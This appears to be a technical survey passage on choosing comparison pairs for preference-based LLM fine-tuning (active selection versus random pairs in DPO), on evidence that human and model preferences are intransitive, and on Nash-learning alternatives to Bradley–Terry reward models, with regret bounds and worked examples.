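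### When random pairs do as well or better

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active preference learning (APL) with random selection in online DPO, training four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. The preferences came from three reward models of varying quality and from OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

APL gave little or no consistent benefit over random selection. With Qwen3-1.7B and a strong reward model as judge, their win rates did not differ significantly. With GPT-5-mini as judge, APL did worse. APL also took about 20 times as long per update.

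APL did help in one fragile case. When Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless using a weak judge's votes, random selection reduced its accuracy on general benchmarks by 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 14 between runs, because some runs collapsed. APL limited the average loss to 0.4 points. Some models beat their starting versions more than 90% of the time while losing over 10 points of benchmark accuracy, so win rates didn't reveal such failures.

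The experiment covers only two data sets, and its results may not carry over to larger models. It also tests only one selection method, APL, which doesn't directly measure uncertainty about people's preferences. APL first picks prompts for which the policy's answers have low probability on average. A request for a poem meets this criterion even if the model predicts people's preferences well. So does any prompt that calls for a long answer, because the formula adds up the negative log-probability of every token. Among these prompts, APL picks the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward, which are the pairs whose winner the model predicts most confidently. APL thus combines two approaches that the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes, selection by uncertainty and selection by margin, the second of which favours clear winners.

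In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested more selection rules. Thirty language models answered each prompt, an ensemble estimated the rewards, and a large language model judged one pair per prompt. The team used each resulting data set to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The team treats differences below 0.008 for DPO and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

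| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain with DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best answer in one posterior draw, worst in another | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest optimistic gap in reward | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large Qwen model's answer against a small one's | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling found good answers, as its theory predicts, but it often compared two good answers with each other, and DPO learned little from those pairs. Pairs of one good and one poor answer worked much better. Using 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two rules that favor large gaps in quality gave better results than using 60,000 random pairs.

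Exploration may have little to do with this success. The best rule for DPO was the Qwen rule, which assumes that the larger model's answer is better and uses no estimates or votes. Melikidze and colleagues also didn't test a greedy rule that pairs the answers with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, so their results don't show whether optimism or random draws improve on the estimates alone.

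### Why the results differ

The table puts the experiments side by side. All gains are relative to the baseline in the same row.

| Experiment | Model | Source of votes | Baseline | Gain | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | reward model | online training, random pairs | higher win rate at every size | an ensemble helps when it also labels extra pairs |
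| Asghari and colleagues | Gemma, 9B | Bradley–Terry simulator | offline RLHF | over 10 times fewer votes | the joint effect of online training and choosing pairs |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3, 8B | reward model | online DPO | 1 point in win rate, 4 on AlpacaEval | the effect of a bonus over three rounds |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3, 8B | reward model | online DPO | 1.6 points in win rate, 5 on AlpacaEval | the same, for a bonus based on past pairs |
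| Li and colleagues | Mistral | reward model | online DPO | −0.9 to 2.6 points in win rate | how bonuses compare under equal conditions |
| Oh and colleagues | four models, 1.7B to 7B | reward models and GPT-5 | online DPO, random pairs | none that is consistent | the value of APL, not of selection in general |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Tulu 3, 8B | language-model judge | DPO, random pairs | −0.03 for uncertain pairs, 0.08 for large gaps | which pairs make good training data |

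Differences in the number of votes don't explain the conflicting results on how to choose pairs. Oh and colleagues used data sets of 10,000 examples, far fewer than the 200,000 votes in the DeepMind experiment. But DeepMind's exploring learner had its tenfold advantage before 20,000 votes, while in *ActiveUltraFeedback* choosing the most uncertain pairs still did worse than choosing at random after 60,000.

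APL chooses both prompts and pairs, while the DeepMind learner takes its prompts in random order and chooses only the pairs. Oh and colleagues didn't test APL's two steps separately, so a poor choice of prompts could have cancelled a benefit from the choice of pairs.

Another possible cause is that APL measures uncertainty without an ensemble. But Melikidze and colleagues used an ensemble, and the most uncertain pairs still made poor training data for DPO, so a good measure of uncertainty is evidently not enough.

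A better explanation is that DPO uses the same pairs both to learn about rewards and to train the policy. The DeepMind rule and the rule in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that picks the most uncertain pair both tend to favour near-ties. If the uncertainty in the reward gap is ±1, the predicted win probability ranges over 46 percentage points when the estimated gap is 0, but over only 10 when it is 3. Near-ties are therefore informative about rewards, but they are poor examples for training a policy. DPO raises the probability of whichever answer won, and with a true gap of 0.1, the worse answer wins 47.5% of the votes.

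A separate reward model avoids this problem. In the DeepMind experiment, the strength of each policy update depends on the predicted win probability minus one half, which is 0.025 for a reward gap of 0.1 and 0.45 for a gap of 3. A vote on a near-tie therefore improves the reward model but hardly changes the policy, which learns mostly from answers at opposite ends of the ranking. By contrast, DPO gives every vote the same weight, 0.5, at the start of training, including votes on near-ties.

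*ActiveUltraFeedback* supports this explanation, because votes on uncertain pairs were worse than votes on random pairs for DPO but about as good for a reward model. Asghari and colleagues also found that methods without a reward model couldn't compete with their online learner. SEA, which combines DPO with an ensemble that labels extra pairs, fits the pattern too.

The explanation is incomplete, however. Even for reward models, choosing the most uncertain pairs in *ActiveUltraFeedback* beat choosing random ones by only 0.019, which the team counts as noise. The answers in those pairs came from 30 other models. The DeepMind learner instead kept choosing among new answers from its own policy as it improved, which may be necessary for a large gain. None of the experiments compares ways of choosing pairs with and without a reward model while keeping everything else the same.

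### Tests with human votes

Software supplied the votes in every experiment in the table. The closest test with human labels is *RLTHF* (2025), which starts with GPT-4o's labels and has people relabel selected pairs over several rounds. On a data set about helpful and harmless answers, human labels equal to 6% of the data raised label accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. The team used a quarter of the data, so people may have relabelled up to 24% of the pairs used. Relabelling a random 24% would by itself have raised accuracy only to about 81%. On a data set of summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% human labels. These results suggest that careful selection can save human work, but the method selects which existing labels to correct and doesn't test whether a policy should explore new answers.

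Zhao and Jun report that, on real preference data sets, their near-tie rules improved on earlier active methods both in the accuracy of the reward model and in picking the best of several answers. This is consistent with the poor results of near-ties in DPO, because Zhao and Jun used the votes to fit rewards, not to train a policy.

*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) studies a service that sends each prompt to the most suitable of several language models. The method compares pairs of models more often when the result is uncertain. On three benchmark data sets, it identified the best models with fewer comparisons than uniform sampling. Because the service chooses among a short list of fixed models, the problem is much closer to a classical dueling bandit than to training a language model.

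## Do human choices follow one hidden reward, and what can be learned if not?

Most of the votes in these experiments came from reward models, whose preferences follow a single reward by construction. People have no such number, but most of the regret bounds so far rely on the assumption that they choose as if they did.

### Three assumptions about people

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, then a beats c at least as often as a beats b, and at least as often as b beats c. Psychologists call this strong stochastic transitivity. It holds for any increasing link function, because the reward gap between a and c is the sum of the other two gaps. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that a beat c at least half the time.

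The model also assumes that the noise in a choice depends only on the size of the reward gap. Suppose people split evenly between a vinegar recipe and a citric acid recipe for descaling a kettle. If we correct a spelling mistake in the vinegar recipe, 99% of people may prefer the corrected version to the original, since nothing else differs. Under the model, the corrected version should then also beat the citric acid recipe 99% of the time. But the spelling would hardly sway anyone who prefers citric acid. Similar answers are easier to compare than very different ones, and a single reward can't represent this difference.

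Finally, the model fits a single reward to all users. If 60% of users firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, the fitted reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every user only slightly preferred A, choosing it 60% of the time. When people disagree, the gap therefore reflects how many of them prefer each answer rather than how much the choice matters to them.

### A cycle that the fit can't see

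Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two times in three, and compare all three pairs equally often. Maximum likelihood fits the rewards so that each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Each option won half its comparisons, so the three fitted rewards are equal and the model predicts an even split for every pair. More comparisons don't change this. The fitted rewards give no basis for choosing among the options, even though each option loses two thirds of its comparisons with one of the others.

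A standard likelihood-ratio test can easily detect the misfit with only 30 votes on each pair. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, the test's result would occur by chance about once in 700 samples. But the test needs votes on all three pairs, and ordinary reward-model training doesn't include such a test.

Votes can form a cycle even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of users rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds of users prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show that a single person can produce the same pattern. Their example is a professor who always meets a student at whichever of two places is nearer. The professor teaches in a different building on each of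 three days, so the ranking of places by distance changes daily, and the choices over the three days form the same two-in-three cycle.

Even so, not every pattern can come from a mixture of consistent rankings. A ranking that puts c above a must also put b above a or c above b. The share of choices for c over a therefore can't exceed the sum of the other two shares, which gives the triangle inequality

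P(a beats b) + P(b beats c) − P(a beats c) ≤ 1.

The two-in-three cycle just satisfies the inequality, with a sum of exactly 1. If each option beat the next 70% of the time, the sum would be 1.1, and no mixture of rankings could produce the votes. The inequality can also fail without a cycle. If someone picks a over b 90% of the time and b over c 90% of the time, the inequality requires them to pick a over c at least 80% of the time. Picking a over c only 70% of the time would violate it but still satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

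### Experiments with gambles

The best-known evidence of cycles in one person's choices is an experiment Amos Tversky published in 1969, described in *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used five lotteries, each with a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when the chances of winning were close, but the better chance when they were far apart. These people would prefer the first lottery to the second, the second to the third and so on, but the last to the first.

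Eighteen students took a pretest. The eight whose choices showed this pattern returned for five weekly sessions and chose from each pair of lotteries 20 times. Five of them significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Because Tversky had selected them for the pattern, the experiment shows at most that some people behave this way, not how many do.

Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test in 1985, and with a corrected test the violation was significant for only one of the eight participants. Regenwetter and colleagues also object that a mixture of consistent rankings can violate weak stochastic transitivity, so they test the triangle inequality instead. According to Ranyard and colleagues, a mixture fits at least six of Tversky's eight participants by this test. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets of choices made by groups of people. Twelve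 violated the inequality, but only four did so significantly, about as many as chance alone could produce.

Later studies have had mixed results. Ranyard and colleagues report that Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, using Bayesian methods, found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's participants and against the triangle inequality for three. Ranyard and colleagues also review replications, in which there is strong evidence against the triangle inequality for about a quarter of the participants. But *Risky decision making* (2016) cites three recent attempts that did not reproduce Tversky's pattern. There are often too few data to tell whether a person's preferences are transitive. With 20 choices per pair, an observed share has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. For five of Tversky's eight participants, a model that allows cycles and one that forbids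 them both fit well.

Cycles can also come from a sensible rule. Suppose three lotteries each pay one of three equally likely amounts. The first pays 2, 4 or 9 dollars, the second pays 1, 6 or 8, and the third pays 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 dollars on average. The first pays more than the second in five cases out of nine, the second more than the third in five out of nine, and the third more than the first in five out of nine. Anyone who picks the lottery more likely to pay more will cycle without making a mistake. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries inspired by a paradox of this kind and found that cycles can be the most common pattern, even after allowing for noisy choices by people with consistent preferences.

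Both sides of this debate give reason to doubt the Bradley–Terry model. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that each choice follows a consistent ranking, but they let a person's ranking change from one choice to the next. The resulting choices can violate strong stochastic transitivity, in which case a single reward doesn't describe them accurately.

### Annotators who disagree

Chatbot answers are very different from gambles, and the more obvious problem with them is that annotators disagree. OpenAI reported that any two annotators of InstructGPT's training data agreed on about 73% of comparisons. This figure is hard to interpret because it would arise if all annotators preferred the same answer but chose the other by mistake 16% of the time, and also if 84% of annotators firmly preferred one answer and 16% firmly preferred the other. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated votes from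 the same people, but a typical data set has only one vote per pair.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such groups in human votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each with its own rewards. One ordering, which spares children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of the human choices. Another, which spares doctors and executives at their expense, accounted for 26%, and a third for the remaining 15%. A single reward would average these into a ranking that few people may hold. But because the mixture model draws an ordering separately for each vote, it can't show whether different people hold these views or the same people waver between them.

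### Choices made by language models

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of people, so it matters whether the models' choices follow one reward. Chawla and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with seven models that anyone can download. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, whom to sacrifice in a Moral Machine crash, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, using four prompt wordings and both orders of each pair.

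For each set of three items, the team measured how far the win rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. Sampling noise alone produces some shortfall, so they simulated how much to expect if the choices followed a single ordering. The simulation assumed only that an item's chance of winning rises with its lead in average win rate, without specifying a link function. The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly all cases, even when the wording and order were fixed. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

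Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the choices. Their test supports a slightly weaker claim, because it uses the lead in average win rate to approximate the reward gap, which works well only when the rewards aren't too spread out. A statistically significant excess can also be small. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for one model on city populations to 9 for another on the Moral Machine.

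A mixture of up to five orderings usually predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. Some of the orderings look like competing values, but others are confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. Mixtures don't explain every shortfall. For Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine, the fitted mixture contained just one ordering, yet the shortfall was about 3 percentage points larger than expected. One possible cause is noise that depends on more than the reward gap.

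### When data fit the model exactly, and what happens otherwise

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming a hidden reward. For a given prompt, let D(a, b) be the share of the data in which a won against b. They prove that the win rates fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly if and only if every answer has a positive weight h for which

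D(a, b)/D(b, a) = h(a)/h(b)

for all the pairs that people compared. The reward is then log h. This means that the odds around any closed loop of compared pairs must multiply to 1. Around the two-in-three cycle they multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

The condition always holds when the winner is drawn from one distribution, p₊, and the loser independently from another, p₋. Then D(a, b) = p₊(a)·p₋(b), so the ratio above is the ratio of the two answers' weights, where each answer's weight is p₊/p₋ and its reward is the log of that weight. For example, an answer that makes up 40% of the winners and 10% of the losers has a reward of log 4, or about 1.39. Conversely, any set of Bradley–Terry win rates could have come from such a process.

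The Bradley–Terry model may therefore fit perfectly even when the data don't reflect people's preferences. One rule in *ActiveUltraFeedback* always counted a large Qwen model's answer as better than a small one's. If the two models write their answers independently, the data satisfy the Bradley–Terry model whatever people think of the answers. The fitted reward then measures how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given text. Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence between winners and losers, as when someone edits a bad answer into a good one, as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit. But if each answer is compared only with its own edited version, the model still fits perfectly because the comparisons form no loops.

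When the condition fails, training still converges to something definite. Pukdee and colleagues show that the average Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

the average of KL(true win probability ‖ fitted win probability),

where the average weights each pair by how often people compare it. The fit is thus the closest Bradley–Terry model to the true win rates on the pairs in the data. With a different choice of pairs, it is a different model.

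In the cycle, if people compare A with C only a tenth as often as the other two pairs, the fit puts A 0.52 above B and B 0.52 above C. It then predicts that A beats C 74% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. If A and B are the rarely compared pair instead, the fit ranks B first, then C, then A. People's preferences are the same in both cases, so the developer determined which option ranks first by choosing how often to show each pair, probably without knowing it.

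Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory on simulated data with 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry win rates so that no reward fitted them, but kept the closest Bradley–Terry model the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards were close to that model's in both cases. The average error in the predicted win rates fell to 2.8 percentage points for the original data, but only to 6.6 for the altered data. Most of the 6.6-point error would remain with any amount of data.

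### Winners without a reward

If there is no hidden reward, "the best answer" needs another definition. Zoghi and colleagues looked for a Condorcet winner, which beats every other answer, but none exists when the top answers beat each other in a cycle. A Borda winner, which has the highest average win rate against the other answers, always exists but can lose to another answer head to head. A von Neumann winner also always exists. It is a random mixture of answers that wins at least half the time against any opponent.

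The definitions can disagree sharply. In the following example, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 90% of the time:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Share in the von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 10% | 35% | 29% |
| B | 40% | – | 70% | 55% | 57% |
| C | 90% | 30% | – | 60% | 14% |

There is no Condorcet winner. C is the Borda winner because it easily beats A, but it has the smallest share in the von Neumann winner because it loses badly to B. If people compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins, so it also puts C first.

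The Borda winner depends on which alternatives are on the list. If we add two reworded copies of B, C's average falls to 45% and B's is 52.5%, so B wins. The copies don't affect the von Neumann winner, except that they can share B's 57%. This is an advantage for language models, which can reword any answer in many ways. But the learner has to choose its answer at random, and more than a quarter of the time it gives A, which loses to C nine times in ten.

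### Learning the game between two policies

Finding a von Neumann winner amounts to solving a game. Two players each choose a policy, and each tries to win as many comparisons as possible. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can gain by changing policy alone, and in this game an equilibrium policy is a von Neumann winner. Nash learning from human feedback adds the usual KL penalty for both players. The first player's payoff is

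J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ beats π₂) − β·KL(π₁‖π_ref) + β·KL(π₂‖π_ref).

The second player tries to minimize the payoff. At the equilibrium, both players use the same policy and the payoff is ½.

Since there is no best reward to fall short of, regret here measures how badly an opponent could beat the learner's policy. The loss in a round is

½ − (the lowest J(π, π₂) that any opponent π₂ can force).

Without the penalty, a policy that always gives C in the example has a loss of 0.2, because B beats C 70% of the time. Some papers define the loss as twice this value.

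*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík et al., 2015) introduced the von Neumann winner to problems with prompts. Its method runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other, one picking the first answer and the other the second. Each copy treats its wins as rewards and shifts weight towards policies that would have won more often. Regret compares the learner's answers with the fixed policy that would have beaten them most often. For K answers and N policies, regret over T rounds is at most of order √(KT log(N/δ)) with probability 1 − δ. With five answers, 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 7,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants. The method needs no assumption about preferences, but it keeps a weight for every policy, which is infeasible for language models.

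The von Neumann winner often mixes only a few answers. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe an algorithm from 2016 that drops answers once they can no longer be part of that mixture. If the winner is unique and mixes s answers, regret is of order √(sT) plus a term that depends on the win rates but not on T. With K = 1,000 answers, s = 3 and T = a million rounds, √(sT) is about 1,700, while √(KT) is about 32,000.

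For the KL-regularized game, Ye and colleagues (2024) achieved regret of order √T without a factor exponential in 1/β. Their method must fit an explicit model of preferences between pairs and solve the game exactly in every round, as Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. Wu and colleagues' proof for greedy sampling also covers this game. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, give its bound as e^(9η)·(log T)², where η = 1/β. The factor e^(9η) is about 8,000 at η = 1 and 5 × 10^11 at η = 3.

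### A preference model with room for cycles

Lee and colleagues remove the exponential factor by assuming more about preferences. In their generalized bilinear model, the probability that a beats b is

σ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)),

where φ(a) lists d features of an answer and Θ is an unknown matrix that changes sign when transposed, so that swapping the answers reverses the odds. Two features are enough for a cycle. Place A, B and C on a circle, 120 degrees apart, and let Θ be 0.8 times the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The expression inside σ is then 0.8 times the sine of the angle from one answer to the next. It equals 0.69 for A against B, for B against C and for C against A, which gives each a two-thirds chance of winning. If one feature is the same for every answer, the model also includes Bradley–Terry with linear rewards as a special case.

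The learner fits Θ, solves the game for that fit and draws its first answer from the solution. The second answer comes from a separate policy whose answers vary in all feature directions by at least some amount c. Regret counts only the first answer and is at most of order

κ·η·d⁴·(log T)²/c, or √(κ/c)·d²·√T·log T,

whichever is lower, with κ the inverse slope as before. The result holds for any strongly convex penalty, not just KL. But c can't exceed 1/d, and assuming that a varied policy is available removes much of the exploration problem. The bounds are also large. With d = 10, c = 0.1, κ = 4 and η = 1, they come to about 76 million and 9 million for a million rounds, ignoring constants. Losing every comparison in all those rounds would cost only 500,000, apart from the penalty.

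Lee and colleagues also analyse a learner that explores first and then commits to one policy. When Θ has low rank 2r, its regret is of order √(ηrT)/c², again leaving out κ. The number of features, d, no longer appears explicitly, but the rate still depends on it through c, since 1/c² is at least d².

### Exploration in Nash learning

Methods that developers can run at scale update the policy directly, as DPO does. Iterative Nash preference optimization (INPO) draws both answers in each pair from the current policy and repeatedly moves the policy towards answers that beat its current ones. Nan and colleagues prove that INPO can stall in the same way as online DPO. In their example, with one comparison per round and β = 0.01, INPO has at least an even chance of making no real progress for the first 9 billion rounds. At β = 0.05, the theorem guarantees a delay of only 17 rounds.

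Their remedy, ENPO, adds two terms. One raises the probability of the policy's own recent answers, which keeps each update small. The other selects an opponent for the next comparisons by finding the policy on whose answers the current policy and some alternative differ most, relative to how much they differ on the pairs collected so far. A learner in a game needs such opponents because its regret depends on the worst-case opponent, which may give answers that nobody has compared.

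Regret is of order √T with no exponential factor, but T is the number of rounds, not votes. Round t uses on the order of t³ votes, so 100 rounds use about 25 million. Halving the average loss takes about 256 times as many votes. A second version, BENPO, reaches regret of order η·D·log T, where D is a form of the eluder dimension, but it must solve the game in every round.

The table leaves out constants and most logarithms of the number of policies or preference models.

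| Method | Regret over T rounds | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| *Contextual Dueling Bandits* | √(KT) | a stored weight for every policy |
| Ye and colleagues | √T | a preference model and an exact solution of the game |
| Wu and colleagues, greedy | e^(9η)·(log T)² | the same |
| Lee and colleagues, greedy | κ·η·d⁴·(log T)²/c | bilinear preferences and a varied second policy |
| Nan and colleagues, ENPO | √T | about t³ votes in round t |
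| Nan and colleagues, BENPO | η·D·log T | a preference model and an exact solution of the game |

The bound in Lee and colleagues' theorem has no factor exponential in 1/β, although Nan and colleagues write that it still has one. The bound depends instead on c, which doesn't involve β.

In experiments with Llama-3-8B, a simplified version of ENPO scored 47.9% on AlpacaEval at its best setting, compared with 45.8% for INPO and 40.8% for XPO, but it scored only 44.3% at INPO's best step size. The preferences came from a reward model, so they couldn't contain cycles. Any gain must therefore come from other differences between the training methods, and the results don't show that Nash learning handles cycles better.

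### Why a single reward may still be good enough

Learning a reward model takes far less information than learning a full model of preferences. For 100 answers, a reward model has 99 independent reward gaps to estimate, while a full preference model has 4,950 win probabilities, one for each pair. With a reward model, a developer can also score a new answer without comparing it to others, so finding the best of 16 candidates takes 16 evaluations instead of up to 120 comparisons.

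Rewards also carry over to pairs that nobody has compared. Pukdee and colleagues trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public data set, and tested them all on one of those sets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback picked the right answer 82% of the time. The other three, two of which were trained on safety data, did so 74% to 78% of the time. A separate reward model supplied the correct answers for this test, so they contained no cycles. The result therefore shows that rewards transfer between topics, but not that they describe people well.

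A misfit is often harmless, because the fitted rewards still rank two answers correctly as long as the error in the gap between them is smaller than the true gap. Suppose answer A beats each of three others 80% of the time, while those three form a cycle in which each beats the next two times in three. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fit gives the three equal rewards and puts A 1.39 above them. It predicts the correct probability for every comparison involving A, which is also the Condorcet, Borda and von Neumann winner. The cycle would matter only if the chatbot had to choose among the other three.

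Problems arise when the leading answers themselves form a cycle or nearly do, and a developer can check for this with relatively few votes. Four leading answers make six pairs. With 100 votes on each pair, a win rate of two thirds has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the developer can detect a strong cycle that a reward model would have averaged away.

Nash learning doesn't solve the problem of disagreement between groups, though. If 60% of users firmly prefer A and 40% prefer B, A is both the von Neumann winner and the answer with the higher fitted reward. Without a KL penalty, both methods would give everyone A. Serving the other 40% requires either information about who is asking or a different objective. MaxMin-RLHF, which Nan and colleagues describe, learns a separate reward for each group and trains the policy towards whichever group it currently serves worst.
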